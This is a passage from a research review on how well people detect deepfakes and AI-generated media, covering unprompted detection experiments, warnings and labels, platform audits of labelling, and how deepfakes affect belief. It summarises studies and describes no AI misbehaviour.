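The last of Groh and colleagues' five experiments was a more sensitive unprompted test. They told 200 people that they would see quotes, audio and video of the kind found on social media, and asked after each one what came to mind. Each person responded to ten of the Trump and Biden speeches, drawn from 16 real ones and 16 fabricated ones with lip-synced video and text-to-speech voices. The researchers used a plain survey page instead of their usual website, Detect Fakes, so that the address wouldn't reveal the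 purpose.

Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item and write at least 50 characters. Three of the researchers read every response and marked whether the writer expressed suspicion that the speech was fabricated. An item counted as suspected if at least two of them marked suspicion. The d′ and criterion in the table are calculated from the two rates.

| Format | Fabricated speeches suspected | Real speeches suspected | d′ | Criterion |
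|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6.0% | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Audio | 13.0% | 8.6% | 0.24 | 1.25 |
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% | 0.21 | 1.56 |

People who had not been told to look for fakes made suspicious remarks about roughly a third of the deepfake videos, five times the rate for real videos. The differences between fake and real were small for audio and transcripts. Each figure is based on roughly 250 responses, so the 4.4-point difference between fabricated and real audio could be due to chance. The transcripts contained the same words as the videos, and half of the speeches were written to clash with what the public thinks the speaker believes. Since the words alone seldom aroused suspicion, viewers of the videos must have been reacting mainly to how the speaker looked and sounded.

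The rates for a direct question come from an earlier experiment in the same series, in which Groh and colleagues asked 302 people whether each of 20 videos was fabricated or authentic, without telling them how many were fake. They correctly identified 72% of the fakes with text-to-speech voices, 83% of the fakes voiced by an actor, and 86% of the real presidential speeches. Some errors clearly came from the content. The real video most often judged fake showed Barack Obama speaking to Dmitry Medvedev near a microphone he didn't know was on, and the most convincing deepfake showed Trump talking about his respect for women.

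The hit rate on text-to-speech deepfakes was thus 72% when the researchers asked about fabrication and 32.4% when they didn't. In signal detection terms, d′ was about 1.66 with the direct question and 1.10 without it, while the criterion rose from 0.25 to 1.01. The higher criterion accounts for most of the drop. With a d′ of 1.66 and the criterion of the unprompted participants, people would have caught about 43% of the deepfakes. With a d′ of 1.10 and the criterion of the prompted ones, they would have caught about 62%. Much of what people lost by not being asked was the readiness to call something fake, and less of it was the ability to tell. (The two experiments had different participants, and the one with the direct question also included satirical videos, so the comparison is rough.)

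### Suspicions that nobody writes down

The 32.4% figure probably underestimates how many people had doubts. Participants wrote about whatever came to mind, and someone who thought Biden's mouth looked odd might still have written about his policies. To check that participants were paying attention, Groh and colleagues also showed them a video in which a man's face and glasses visibly transform. The coders found no recognizable suspicion in 13.5% of the responses to it. Some of those participants may not have been watching, but others may have taken the effect for granted and commented on something else.

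The rate also depends on how the coders read ambiguous remarks. All three marked a suspicion in 9% of the responses, exactly two did in another 3%, and only one did in a further 11%. Counting every response that at least one coder marked would have raised the overall rate from 12% to 23%. One coder marked 22% of responses, while the other two marked 11% each. Agreement was lowest for transcripts, where a remark such as wondering whether "what he says were true" can be about the speaker's honesty or about the recording.

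Other features of the experiment push the rate up. Few people on social media spend 30 seconds on a post and then have to write a comment about it. Half of the speeches were fabricated, so by the eighth or ninth a participant may have begun to expect fakes. To test this kind of priming, the researchers showed the video of the transforming face first to a random half of the participants and last to the others. Seeing this obvious fake first raised voiced suspicion by similar amounts for real speeches (6.3 points) and fabricated ones (7.4 points), though the second increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

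Lewis and colleagues found almost no sign that participants noticed fakes unprompted, while Groh and colleagues found considerable evidence that they did. Differences between the fakes probably explain much of the gap, since a lip-synced president with a synthetic voice gives viewers more to notice than Ume's Tom Cruise deepfake. The timing of the question may also matter. Groh and colleagues asked after every speech, while Lewis and colleagues asked once, after five clips, by which time a viewer could have forgotten a passing doubt.

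Wegmann and colleagues had participants watch without prompting and then asked them a direct question, so the design falls between a direct test and an open question. When both the face and the voice were synthetic, 54% said that someone had altered the video, compared with 42% when only the face was synthetic, 32% when only the narration was, and 14% for the original. Those rates are high for people who hadn't been looking for fakes, but the fakes were crude by current standards, with a face generated at 256 by 256 pixels and pasted into the picture.

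Viewers don't always report even an obvious fault. In another of Wegmann and colleagues' experiments, a semi-transparent copy of the picture drifted over the original for the whole two minutes, yet about a quarter of viewers didn't answer yes when asked about alteration. Some may have blamed the camera or their internet connection, which is reasonable when no one has mentioned manipulation.

### Newer generators

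There is least unprompted evidence about the fakes that people are now most likely to see. Lewis and colleagues published in 2023, Wegmann and colleagues collected their data that year, and Groh and colleagues made their fake speeches with tools from the same period. Shi and colleagues come closest to an unprompted study with a recent generator, Veo. When participants were only watching, their eyes moved in almost the same way over Veo clips as over real ones. That fits with viewers not noticing anything, but they may have had suspicions that their eye movements didn't show, and the researchers didn't ask about suspicions in that half of the experiment. When they did ask, participants were right 66.4% of the time.

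Ramos lists a 2026 study of conversation rather than video, in which 21 women talked to a partner without knowing whether it was a person or a program. They could not correctly tell when the partner had been a human experimenter. With 21 participants, the study is weak evidence at most.

If newer fakes lowered viewers' d′ to 0.5, and viewers still voiced suspicion of 6% of real videos, as Groh and colleagues' participants did, they would voice suspicion of about 15% of deepfakes instead of 32%. This is a rough calculation, and testing it would require repeating the experiment with current generators.

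### Warnings, payment and advice

A warning should help people who miss fakes because they aren't looking for them, but Köbis and colleagues tested one on people who were already looking. They told all 210 participants that half of the clips were fake. One group then read a text about the harm deepfakes can do and answered a question about it. Another group could earn a £3 bonus that depended on their answer to one randomly chosen clip. On average, the control group got 9.11 of 16 clips right, the group that read the text 9.34, and the bonus group 9.24.

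These differences are tiny, and with about 70 people in each group, the experiment makes a gain of much more than five percentage points unlikely. Köbis and colleagues infer that people lack the ability to spot deepfakes, not the motivation. But more than three-quarters of the participants rated their own motivation at 6 or 7 out of 7, and paid volunteers on Prolific tend to be conscientious, so the text and the money may have had little room to increase motivation. The text also gave no hint of what a deepfake looks like, so it could have made people care more without helping them detect one.

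Advice on what to look for had a bigger effect. For *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg showed 280 people 20 faces each, drawn from equal pools of photographs and StyleGAN2 fakes. One group first looked at 20 example fakes. Another read a list of ten telltale signs, such as mismatched earrings or an impossible background, and a third group read the list and also saw reminders under every face. The control group ranked greeting messages, so that everyone had something to do before the test. (Köbis and colleagues' control group had no such task, which Bray and colleagues criticize.)

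| Group | Fakes called fake | Real faces called fake | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 51.8% | 31.6% | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Example fakes | 62.0% | 40.4% | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Advice | 62.3% | 34.2% | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Advice with reminders | 69.1% | 39.5% | 0.77 | −0.12 |

People who had the advice in front of them caught far more fakes than the control group, but they also mistook more real faces for fakes. On average, they labelled 10.9 of the 20 faces "AI-generated", against 8.4 in the control group. Looking at example fakes made people more likely to answer "fake" but had almost no other effect. Advice seems to have slightly improved d′, a measure of how well people tell real faces from fakes. Overall accuracy rose only from 59.7% to 64.3%, a gain the researchers could not distinguish from chance. The true gain might be nothing or as much as ten percentage points.

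Participants cited accessories that make no sense more often than any other sign of a fake, and were wrong almost as often as they were right. They mentioned odd clothing fabric and mismatched earrings less often, but the face usually was fake when they did. A shorter list might therefore help more than ten items that people apply to every face.

Ternovski and colleagues tested a warning on people who had no other reason to think about fakes. In one experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor posing as a politician promise to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake of it. A random subset of each half also saw a notice above the clip that said computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. The notice did not say that this clip was fake.

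At the end, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the average by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 for the real video, so it made people more doubtful of both without helping them tell the two apart. The test was close to impossible, though, because the researchers had trained the deepfake on footage of the same actor, which meant it put a copy of the man's face onto the man himself. Participants couldn't distinguish the two versions even without a warning. The experiment therefore can't show whether a warning would help people spot a fake with visible faults.

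The warning in this experiment made people more suspicious, but the text in Köbis and colleagues' experiment did not, probably because their participants already knew that half the clips were fake. A general warning has most effect on people who have not yet considered that a video might be fake, which includes most people watching videos online.

The warning also made people more likely to doubt a genuine clip of Mitt Romney, from a 2002 debate in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose. Ternovski and colleagues chose the clip because this position was unusual for a Republican. With the warning, 34.6% of viewers agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% without it. The share who accepted that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, which was true, fell by 14.1 percentage points. Ternovski and colleagues caution that they tested only an alarming kind of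 message, shown immediately before the clip, and that the effect may fade with time.

Other kinds of teaching may do better. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher writes that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. As with the advice on faces, this is useful only if people don't also reject more genuine videos.

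## Evidence from simulated feeds and real platforms

Even in an unprompted experiment, the researchers choose what people watch and make sure they watch it. On a social media platform, people skip most posts, recognize some of the accounts, read captions and comments, and can look things up. Cooke and colleagues' survey imitated scrolling through a feed but omitted most of these other features.

### How a feed differs from a test

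| Difference | What happens in a feed | Likely effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | Many posts get a second or two | Lowers it |
| Choice of what to watch | People linger on what interests them and skip the rest | Lowers it for skipped posts, unclear for the others |
| Captions | A story comes with the picture | Raises it if the story is implausible, lowers it if the story is moving |
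| Known sources | People may know who posted the item | Raises it for dubious accounts, lowers it when a friend passes on a fake |
| Comments | Other people's reactions are visible | Raises it if someone points out the fake, lowers it if everyone plays along |
| Notes and labels | Some posts carry a correction or an AI label | Raises it where they appear, but a missing label may reassure people wrongly |
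| Time to check | People can search for the source | Raises it for those who bother |
| No question asked | Nobody asks whether the item is real | Lowers it |

The entries for scrolling and for not being asked about fakes have the best support. Short viewing times lowered scores in two experiments, and participants in Groh and colleagues' study voiced suspicion of far fewer deepfake speeches when nobody asked them about fakes.

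Eye movements suggest one reason casual viewers miss so much. In one of Shi and colleagues' AI clips, an orange ball rolls quickly across the picture while a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown. Participants who thought the clip was real had looked more at other parts of the picture than those who recognized it as AI. The participants were searching for signs of AI, and someone scrolling past would have even less reason to watch the tennis ball.

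The evidence on captions and comments comes mainly from Facebook. Dolan (2026), in *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI-generated images on Facebook*, describes a study by Márk Miskolczi of Corvinus University of Budapest. Miskolczi collected 146 AI images from 12 pages that mass-produce sentimental posts, removed comments that looked automated, and analysed the remaining 9,082. People sent prayers and good wishes to elderly couples and lonely children who did not exist, even when the pictures had visible faults. Miskolczi argues that the emotional stories in the captions distracted people from those faults, and that supportive comments, some from bots, made the posts look genuine to later readers. People were more doubtful of pictures about ethnic conflict.

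Miskolczi did not compare the same pictures with and without captions or comments, so the study can't show how much either matters. A blessing typed under a picture is weak evidence of belief, because many people commented to feel less alone or to get a reply. People who recognized a picture as fake may have scrolled past without commenting. The sample also leaves out the most convincing fakes, since Miskolczi picked images partly by looking for visual errors.

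People can rely less on knowing the source when a platform shows them more posts from strangers. In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied pages that posted AI images of cabins, children, wood carvings and Jesus without saying that the images were AI-generated. Many users did not seem to recognize the images as synthetic. According to Facebook's reports, recommended posts from pages users did not follow rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023.

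Having time to check helps only if people check before they react. Scientific American makes this point in its introduction to an interview with Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, saying that a fake has done its damage by the time someone disproves it.

Some of these effects raise detection scores and others lower them, and nobody has measured them together, so a test score can't simply be adjusted up or down to estimate how well people detect synthetic media in a feed.

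### Mock feeds

Researchers can put AI items in a mock feed and record what people do, but they have seldom used such feeds to study detection. Most of the studies that come close still ask people to judge each item.

In *Are Deep Learning-Generated Social Media Profiles Indistinguishable from Real Profiles?* (2022), Rossi, Mukkamala and colleagues showed 375 people a simulated feed with real and generated profiles and posts. Even wholly generated profiles, with posts by an advanced text generator, were difficult to identify. But participants were asked to label profiles and posts as real or generated, so they were taking a detection test, even though the material was presented as a feed. The generators also date from 2022 or earlier.

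*Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) used a quiz in which 268 people classified 32 images one at a time, half of them altered. Its only link to social media was that the pictures came from a Reddit community for Photoshop edits. People who got no feedback classified about 18 of the 32 images correctly, and those who were told of their mistakes classified about 22 correctly. Slower answers were slightly less accurate, probably because people hesitate over difficult pictures. Kamali and colleagues' finding that extra time helps is better evidence on this question, because they assigned viewing times at random.

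Two other studies show that a realistic feed is feasible, though neither is about detection. For *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026), researchers built a phone app called Spark Social and recruited people to try it as a new social network. Participants downloaded it from an app store, set up a profile, then read, posted and commented for a set time, such as 15 minutes. All the other accounts were bots running on an OpenAI language model. The design depends on participants believing the bots are people. Asking them at the end whether they had suspected otherwise would make the study an unprompted detection experiment.

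*Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025) measured how long participants browsed real Instagram posts whose pictures the researchers had edited to change their emotional effect. After 30 seconds, a button let participants move to a second feed with unedited pictures, though they could stay in the first for up to 300 seconds. The editing affected when they moved on, but the timing alone can't show whether anyone noticed it, because people may leave a feed when the pictures bore them or when something looks artificial.

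### Liking and sharing

In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 105 participants, nearly all undergraduates, how they would react to six AI images with labels and two real photographs without labels in a feed. The labels ranged from "AI-generated" alone to a text that also named the AI model and warned that the picture might not show real events. Longer labels did not change how likely participants said they were to like, share or comment on an image, or to look for more information. Participants were more likely to like pictures of subjects such as landscapes and animals, and more likely to look for more information about pictures of subjects such as protests and police.

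Chen and colleagues labelled every AI image, so their experiment can't show whether labelling itself affects engagement. They also point out that participants had to look at every label, whereas people in a real feed can easily overlook one.

LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, tested a prototype feed in which creators explain where, how and why they used AI. Fifteen viewers judged nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They found the explanations useful, but liking an explanation did not reliably lead them to trust what the picture showed. Because the sample was small and the participants had come to examine posts, the results can't be used to estimate how many users would open such an explanation while browsing.

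*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most recent study of sharing. In November 2025, the researchers showed 18 silent clips of everyday scenes to 973 US adults. Nine clips were filmed and nine were generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. After each clip, participants said whether it was AI-generated, how certain they were, and how likely they would be to share it with family or friends if it appeared in their feed. They were right 62.5% of the time, with an average d′ of 0.66. Their criterion was 0.02, so they showed almost no bias toward either answer.

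On average, participants judged their own skill well. Before they started, they expected to get 62% right, and their average certainty was 64%. But they ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high relative to others. Those who were more certain than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share clips and more likely to call them human-made.

This fits the worry that overconfident people spread fakes, but it is a correlation. Someone who tends to pick the high end of any scale would look both overconfident and eager to share. The average willingness to share was also low, at 2.4 on a seven-point scale, and saying you would share a clip has no consequences.

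The order of the questions matters too. Hoq and colleagues cite an experiment by Epstein and colleagues in which people who reflected on the accuracy of headlines became better at sharing true rather than false ones. Xue and colleagues' participants had just decided whether each clip was real, so they may have been more careful about sharing than they would be in a feed, where they might never consider whether a clip is real. Thinking about what friends would enjoy may also make people worse at judging what is real. Testing that would require asking some participants about sharing first.

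None of these studies recorded whether people who were scrolling freely stopped at an AI post, doubted it, or could pick it out afterwards. Researchers could test this on an app like Spark Social by adding AI pictures to the feeds of a random half of users, timing how long each picture stayed on screen, and asking about fakes only at the end.

### The fake-hunters of r/RealOrAI

There is some evidence on detection from real platforms, but most of it comes from people who look for fakes on purpose. Members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI post images, videos and recordings and discuss whether they are AI-made. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) analysed the community's activity from May 2025, when a moderating bot began running, to April 2026.

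Members mark a post "HELP" if they don't know whether the item is AI and "GUESS" if they do and want to test the others. Commenters who say that an item is AI must give a reason, and nobody may reveal the answer to a "GUESS" post in the comments. After 12 hours the bot publishes a score from 0 (everyone thinks the item is real) to 1 (everyone thinks it is AI). The person who posted the item tells the bot the true answer privately.

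Of 898 "GUESS" posts, 285 had both a score and an answer. Elmas used a score of 0.5 as the cutoff between "real" and "AI" verdicts.

| | Community said AI | Community said real |
|---|---|---|
| 119 AI posts | 95 | 24 |
| 166 real posts | 55 | 111 |

The community judged 206 of the 285 posts correctly (72.3%), compared with the 58% it would have scored by calling every post real. Its hit rate was 79.8% and its false-alarm rate 33.1%, which gives a d′ of 1.27 and a criterion of −0.20. The negative criterion means it leaned towards answering "AI", unlike participants in most tests. Photographs accounted for 34 of the 55 false alarms.

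The community also grew more suspicious of real posts. The odds that it would call one AI rose by about 16% a month, or roughly fivefold over eleven months if the trend was steady. It also seemed to get better at catching AI posts, though that trend just missed the usual threshold for significance. The two changes roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy. Elmas writes in the introduction that accuracy declined over the period, but the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.22). The data can't show why suspicion grew. Members may have become more distrustful, generators may have improved, or people may have posted different kinds of items.

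Elmas also used language models to sort 10,745 comments by the reasons they gave. About 70% mentioned something visible or audible, such as a hand or a shadow, and only 4% traced the item to its source, for example with a reverse image search. The ban on revealing answers probably discourages such searches. But when the bot summarized whole discussions (mostly of "HELP" posts), 21% of its summaries mentioned a source. One person who finds the original photograph can settle the question for everyone, which helps explain how a group can do better than its members could by looking alone.

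The 72.3% is a poor guide to ordinary viewers. Members of r/RealOrAI joined because they enjoy looking for fakes, every post asks them whether it is real, and they have half a day to discuss it. They can read each other's arguments, so one early comment may sway the rest. All of this should make them better at spotting fakes than someone scrolling alone. But people post items there because they are hard to judge, and a typical AI image in a feed may be easier. Only 37% of those who posted "GUESS" items gave the bot an answer, and Elmas suspects those who did were more confident.

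Elmas compares the score with the 62% in Microsoft's quiz and suggests that discussion gave the community an advantage. That is plausible, but the two groups judged different items.

The community's errors also matter for ordinary feeds, because its members may suspect AI in similar ways to people who call things "AI" in comment sections elsewhere. In the "GUESS" posts, 42% of the verified items were AI. If only one item in ten were AI and the error rates stayed the same, about a fifth of the "AI" verdicts would be right.

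### How common synthetic media are

Most tests make half the items fake, and nobody knows how close that is to the share of fakes people see outside tests. In October 2026, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported Farid's estimate that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. The summary at the top of the story doesn't give a count to support the estimate or define "fake", which could mean AI-made, edited, staged or untrue. Until someone produces a count, the estimate is best treated as an expert's impression.

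The available counts are lower, though they measure other things. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites a June 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics that found AI-generated content in about a quarter of the top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok.

For their own audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. They searched for 15 keywords on risky subjects, such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and five about AI, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, 400 from the risk keywords and 100 from the AI keywords.

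They judged 177 of the 500 posts to be wholly or partly generated or manipulated, but only 75 to be deepfakes. They followed EU guidelines, which define a deepfake more broadly than most researchers do. It can show a place, an object or an event as well as a person, as long as it resembles something that could exist and would falsely appear authentic. The other 102 posts were infographics or illustrations, showed things that can't exist, or did not look realistic. Of the 400 posts found using risk keywords, 43 (11%) were deepfakes.

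AI-made content is therefore a much larger category than AI-made content that could pass for real, and content that could pass for real doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. Rijsbosch and colleagues judged each post as a viewer with little digital experience might, watching once at normal speed and disregarding any AI label or watermark. They did not measure whether viewers believed anything false. A realistic AI clip of a cat misleads people about where it came from and probably about little else, while the fabricated war footage in the sample could mislead them about a war. Genuine footage with a false caption can also do this, but these counts don't include it.

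Rijsbosch and colleagues warn that their figures are not rates for whole platforms, because their keywords determined which posts they found. The figures may also be too low, because the researchers counted a post as generated only if it showed clear signs of AI generation. Five posts in which they found no such signs carried an AI label from the platform.

The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few posts attracted most of the viewing. AI content's share of what people watch could therefore be well above or below its share of posts. This is one reason Farid's estimate, which concerns widely viewed content, could differ from the post counts without either being wrong.

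### How much of it carries a label

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create, and lists clear marking of realistic fakes as one way to do so. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required companies that offer AI generators to put machine-readable signals in their output, with a few extra months for existing systems to comply. Platforms can detect these signals and label the content automatically.

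Rijsbosch and colleagues found a platform label on 14 of the 43 deepfakes from risk keywords, or 33%. With so few posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. Rates for individual platforms ranged from 20% to 50%, but each is based on about ten posts.

They also uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI tools, all made from a prompt for a realistic person walking down a street. A day later, they checked for labels. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%, although 15 of the 17 files carried signals that free tools could detect. The publication Indicator had earlier run a similar test with images and videos from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

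| Platform | Uploads labelled, Indicator | Uploads labelled, September 2026 | Risk-keyword posts with an AI label | Labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% | 19% | 60% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% | 11% | 100% |
| X | Not tested | 41% | 1% | 100% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% | 5% | 82% |

Labelling has probably improved, although the two tests used different files. Other earlier audits also found lower rates. In June 2025, AI Forensics found labels or AI hashtags on about half of TikTok's AI posts and on fewer than a quarter of Instagram's. A study of automated TikTok accounts two months later found that TikTok itself had labelled only 1% of the posts, and that the people running the accounts had added most of the other labels.

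Creators still apply about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, and they have reasons not to disclose AI use. One creator told LeeYouk that they hadn't disclosed using AI to extend magazine pictures because they feared viewers would assume the whole post was AI-made and scroll past.

The 61% also comes from files whose makers had hidden nothing. Someone who wants to deceive can remove the signals, and platforms often remove them anyway. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own uploads, most of the original signals were gone, except those that only Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read. A video saved from one platform and posted on another may therefore carry no mark that the second platform would recognize.

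A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a post is genuine. Of the 400 posts from risk keywords, 29 were unlabelled deepfakes. If about 9% of those 400 posts carried a label, as in the full collection, then roughly 8% of the unlabelled posts were deepfakes, compared with 11% of all 400.

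## Experiments that measure belief, memory and sharing

AI labels and a viewer's own skill at spotting fakes prevent deception only if people discount what they know to be fake. Detection scores don't measure whether people do this.

Suppose a deepfake shows an official admitting to a bribe. Of two viewers who miss the fake, one believes the confession and the other assumes the official was joking. Of two viewers who spot it, one dismisses the confession and the other still thinks the official is probably corrupt. A detection test scores the first two viewers as wrong and the last two as right, although one viewer in each pair now holds a false belief about the official's honesty.

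*Beyond Credibility* (2025) points out that researchers often measure deception by asking how credible an item seems, which misses false beliefs and changes in attitude.

### The same false claim in video, audio and text

Researchers can measure what a deepfake adds by comparing it with the same false claim in another form. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, did this with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. Participants saw a mock Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about the candidate Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, a fake recording, a written report or a comic impersonation. Other feeds contained an ordinary attack advertisement or nothing extra.

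The deepfake deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the fake recording 44% and the written report 42%, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, an account from WashU, where Lucas works. The deepfake made people think worse of Warren, but not significantly more than the recording, the text or the advertisement did. Some voters will believe a scandal about a politician they dislike on almost any evidence, so the 42% doesn't measure how many people's minds the video changed.

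A video gives people more to find fault with than a headline does, which may offset any extra trust they place in video. In Groh and colleagues' study of political speeches, people told real from fake much more accurately when they watched videos with sound than when they read transcripts. A deepfake without visible or audible faults might have an advantage over text that the 2020 deepfakes lacked.

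*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review of 22 studies, found only six that compared deepfakes with other forms of misinformation. In two, people rated deepfakes as more vivid and credible than text, and in another two, they rated them as no more credible. The remaining two, on false memories, also found no advantage for deepfakes. Unconvincing deepfakes may explain some of these results, because only four of the 20 experimental studies in the review reported checking whether their deepfake was convincing. In a more recent experiment in Ireland, described in PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, a student's deepfakes of Irish politicians fooled some people but may have worked no better than plain text.

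Comparison groups matter just as much when researchers measure false belief directly. The review includes Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment, in which 16% of people wrongly said that Barack Obama had insulted Donald Trump as shown in a deepfake. The 2,005 British participants each saw one of three versions of the video. Two were short clips with no explanation, and the third was the full video, which reveals that an actor is speaking through a synthetic Obama.

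| Version | Said Obama had used the insult | Said they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video, with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

People who saw the reveal were as likely as people who didn't to say that Obama had used the insult. The 16% therefore can't be the share that the deepfake deceived. Some participants may have thought that he had said it on another occasion, or answered carelessly. The short clips did leave eight or nine more people in every hundred unsure than the full version did, and people who were unsure trusted news on social media slightly less. Every participant saw some version of the video, so the experiment can't show whether even the full version affected what people believed.

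In *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, Kang and Valadez (2025) pooled 24 experiments with 20,685 participants from ten countries. Their clearest overall result was that deepfakes heightened emotions. The effects on credibility and willingness to share depended on participants' media literacy, which is the ability to judge where a message comes from and what its purpose is. Strong emotions aren't evidence of a false belief, because people can be angry about a video they know is fake. Average credibility ratings are also hard to interpret, because a low rating might come from viewers who noticed the fake or from viewers who found the story unlikely.

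### People who know that a video is fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether people discount a deepfake after a warning. In two of its three experiments, participants watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seems to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". After the video, participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 for "impossible to say". A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

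In the second experiment, the average rating was −0.29 in the control group, 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 among those who saw it with the specific warning. The warning removed about 60% of the video's effect. With no other evidence against Carter, someone who fully discounted the video should have answered about 0. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, but in the first experiment too, warned viewers thought Carter guiltier than the control group did. In the third, the video showed a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, and warned viewers still leaned towards believing her.

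Clark and Lewandowsky also asked participants whether they thought the video was a deepfake and why they considered the person guilty or not. The table uses their counts to show how many people fell into each combination of spotting the deepfake or not and believing what it showed or not. It covers the 199 people in the three experiments who saw a deepfake after some kind of warning. Of these, 40 were warned only that deepfakes exist.

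| | Judged the person guilty because of the video | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the video was a deepfake | 64 | 65 |
| Thought it was real, or were unsure | 45 | 25 |

Half of the people who thought the confession video was a deepfake still relied on it, compared with 64% of the others. In the first experiment, the two shares were almost equal (54% and 52%). The overall difference may not show that recognizing a fake protects people, because finding the confession believable may have led some people to conclude that the video was real.

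Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting may explain some of this. Carter doesn't exist, so participants may have accepted his confession as part of a story, as a film audience would. They had also learned almost nothing else about him. Another problem is the attention check, which asked where Carter said the money was hidden. The analysis excluded people who failed it, which probably removed those who stopped listening because the video was fake, the people a warning protects best.

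*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard, Clark, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness saying she saw a local politician, Christian Whittaker, at the wheel. A warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt, but they stayed higher than in a control group that had only read about the crash. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard a voiceover describing the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the voiceover removed only about half of the video's effect.

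The warned viewers had some reason to suspect Whittaker, because their warning said only that the video's content was "likely to be false". The control group had not heard anyone accuse him of causing the crash. A better comparison would be a group that read that a fake video accused Whittaker, but did not watch it.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people hold on to a false accusation because rejecting it leaves a gap in the story. If Whittaker wasn't driving, participants didn't know who was. Outside an experiment, people often know more about the person in the video, and a warning may work better when the fake contradicts what they know that person has said or done.

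The first experiment also provides some evidence on people who became suspicious without a warning. When the witness spoke with a British accent, viewers who were more inclined to call the video a deepfake tended to think Whittaker less guilty, but the correlation was weak (−0.24). When the same witness had an Indian accent, the correlation was −0.10, which could be chance. Spearing and colleagues measured suspicion with a single question, which may have made the link look weaker than it is.

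Real politicians can also lose support because of videos that viewers doubt. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) reports experiments in the United States and the Netherlands. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, writes that the clips reduced support for the targeted politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. Because these viewers only suspected a fake, some may still have thought the clip could be real.

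### Labelled arguments

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labelling an AI-written argument as AI-written makes it less persuasive. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label.

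On average, support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a margin of error of about two points either way. If the label had cancelled half of the effect, the difference would have been clear. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they said they would share it. More than nine in ten believed the label they saw, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

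"Expert AI model" is a flattering label, and a plain "AI-generated" might work differently. Even without a label, 31% of readers thought that AI had written the message, which reduces the difference a label could make. Gallegos and colleagues needed messages that would persuade, so they chose policies that few people hold firm views on. The results may not apply to topics people have already made up their minds about.

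Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that AI labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

### False memories from edited pictures

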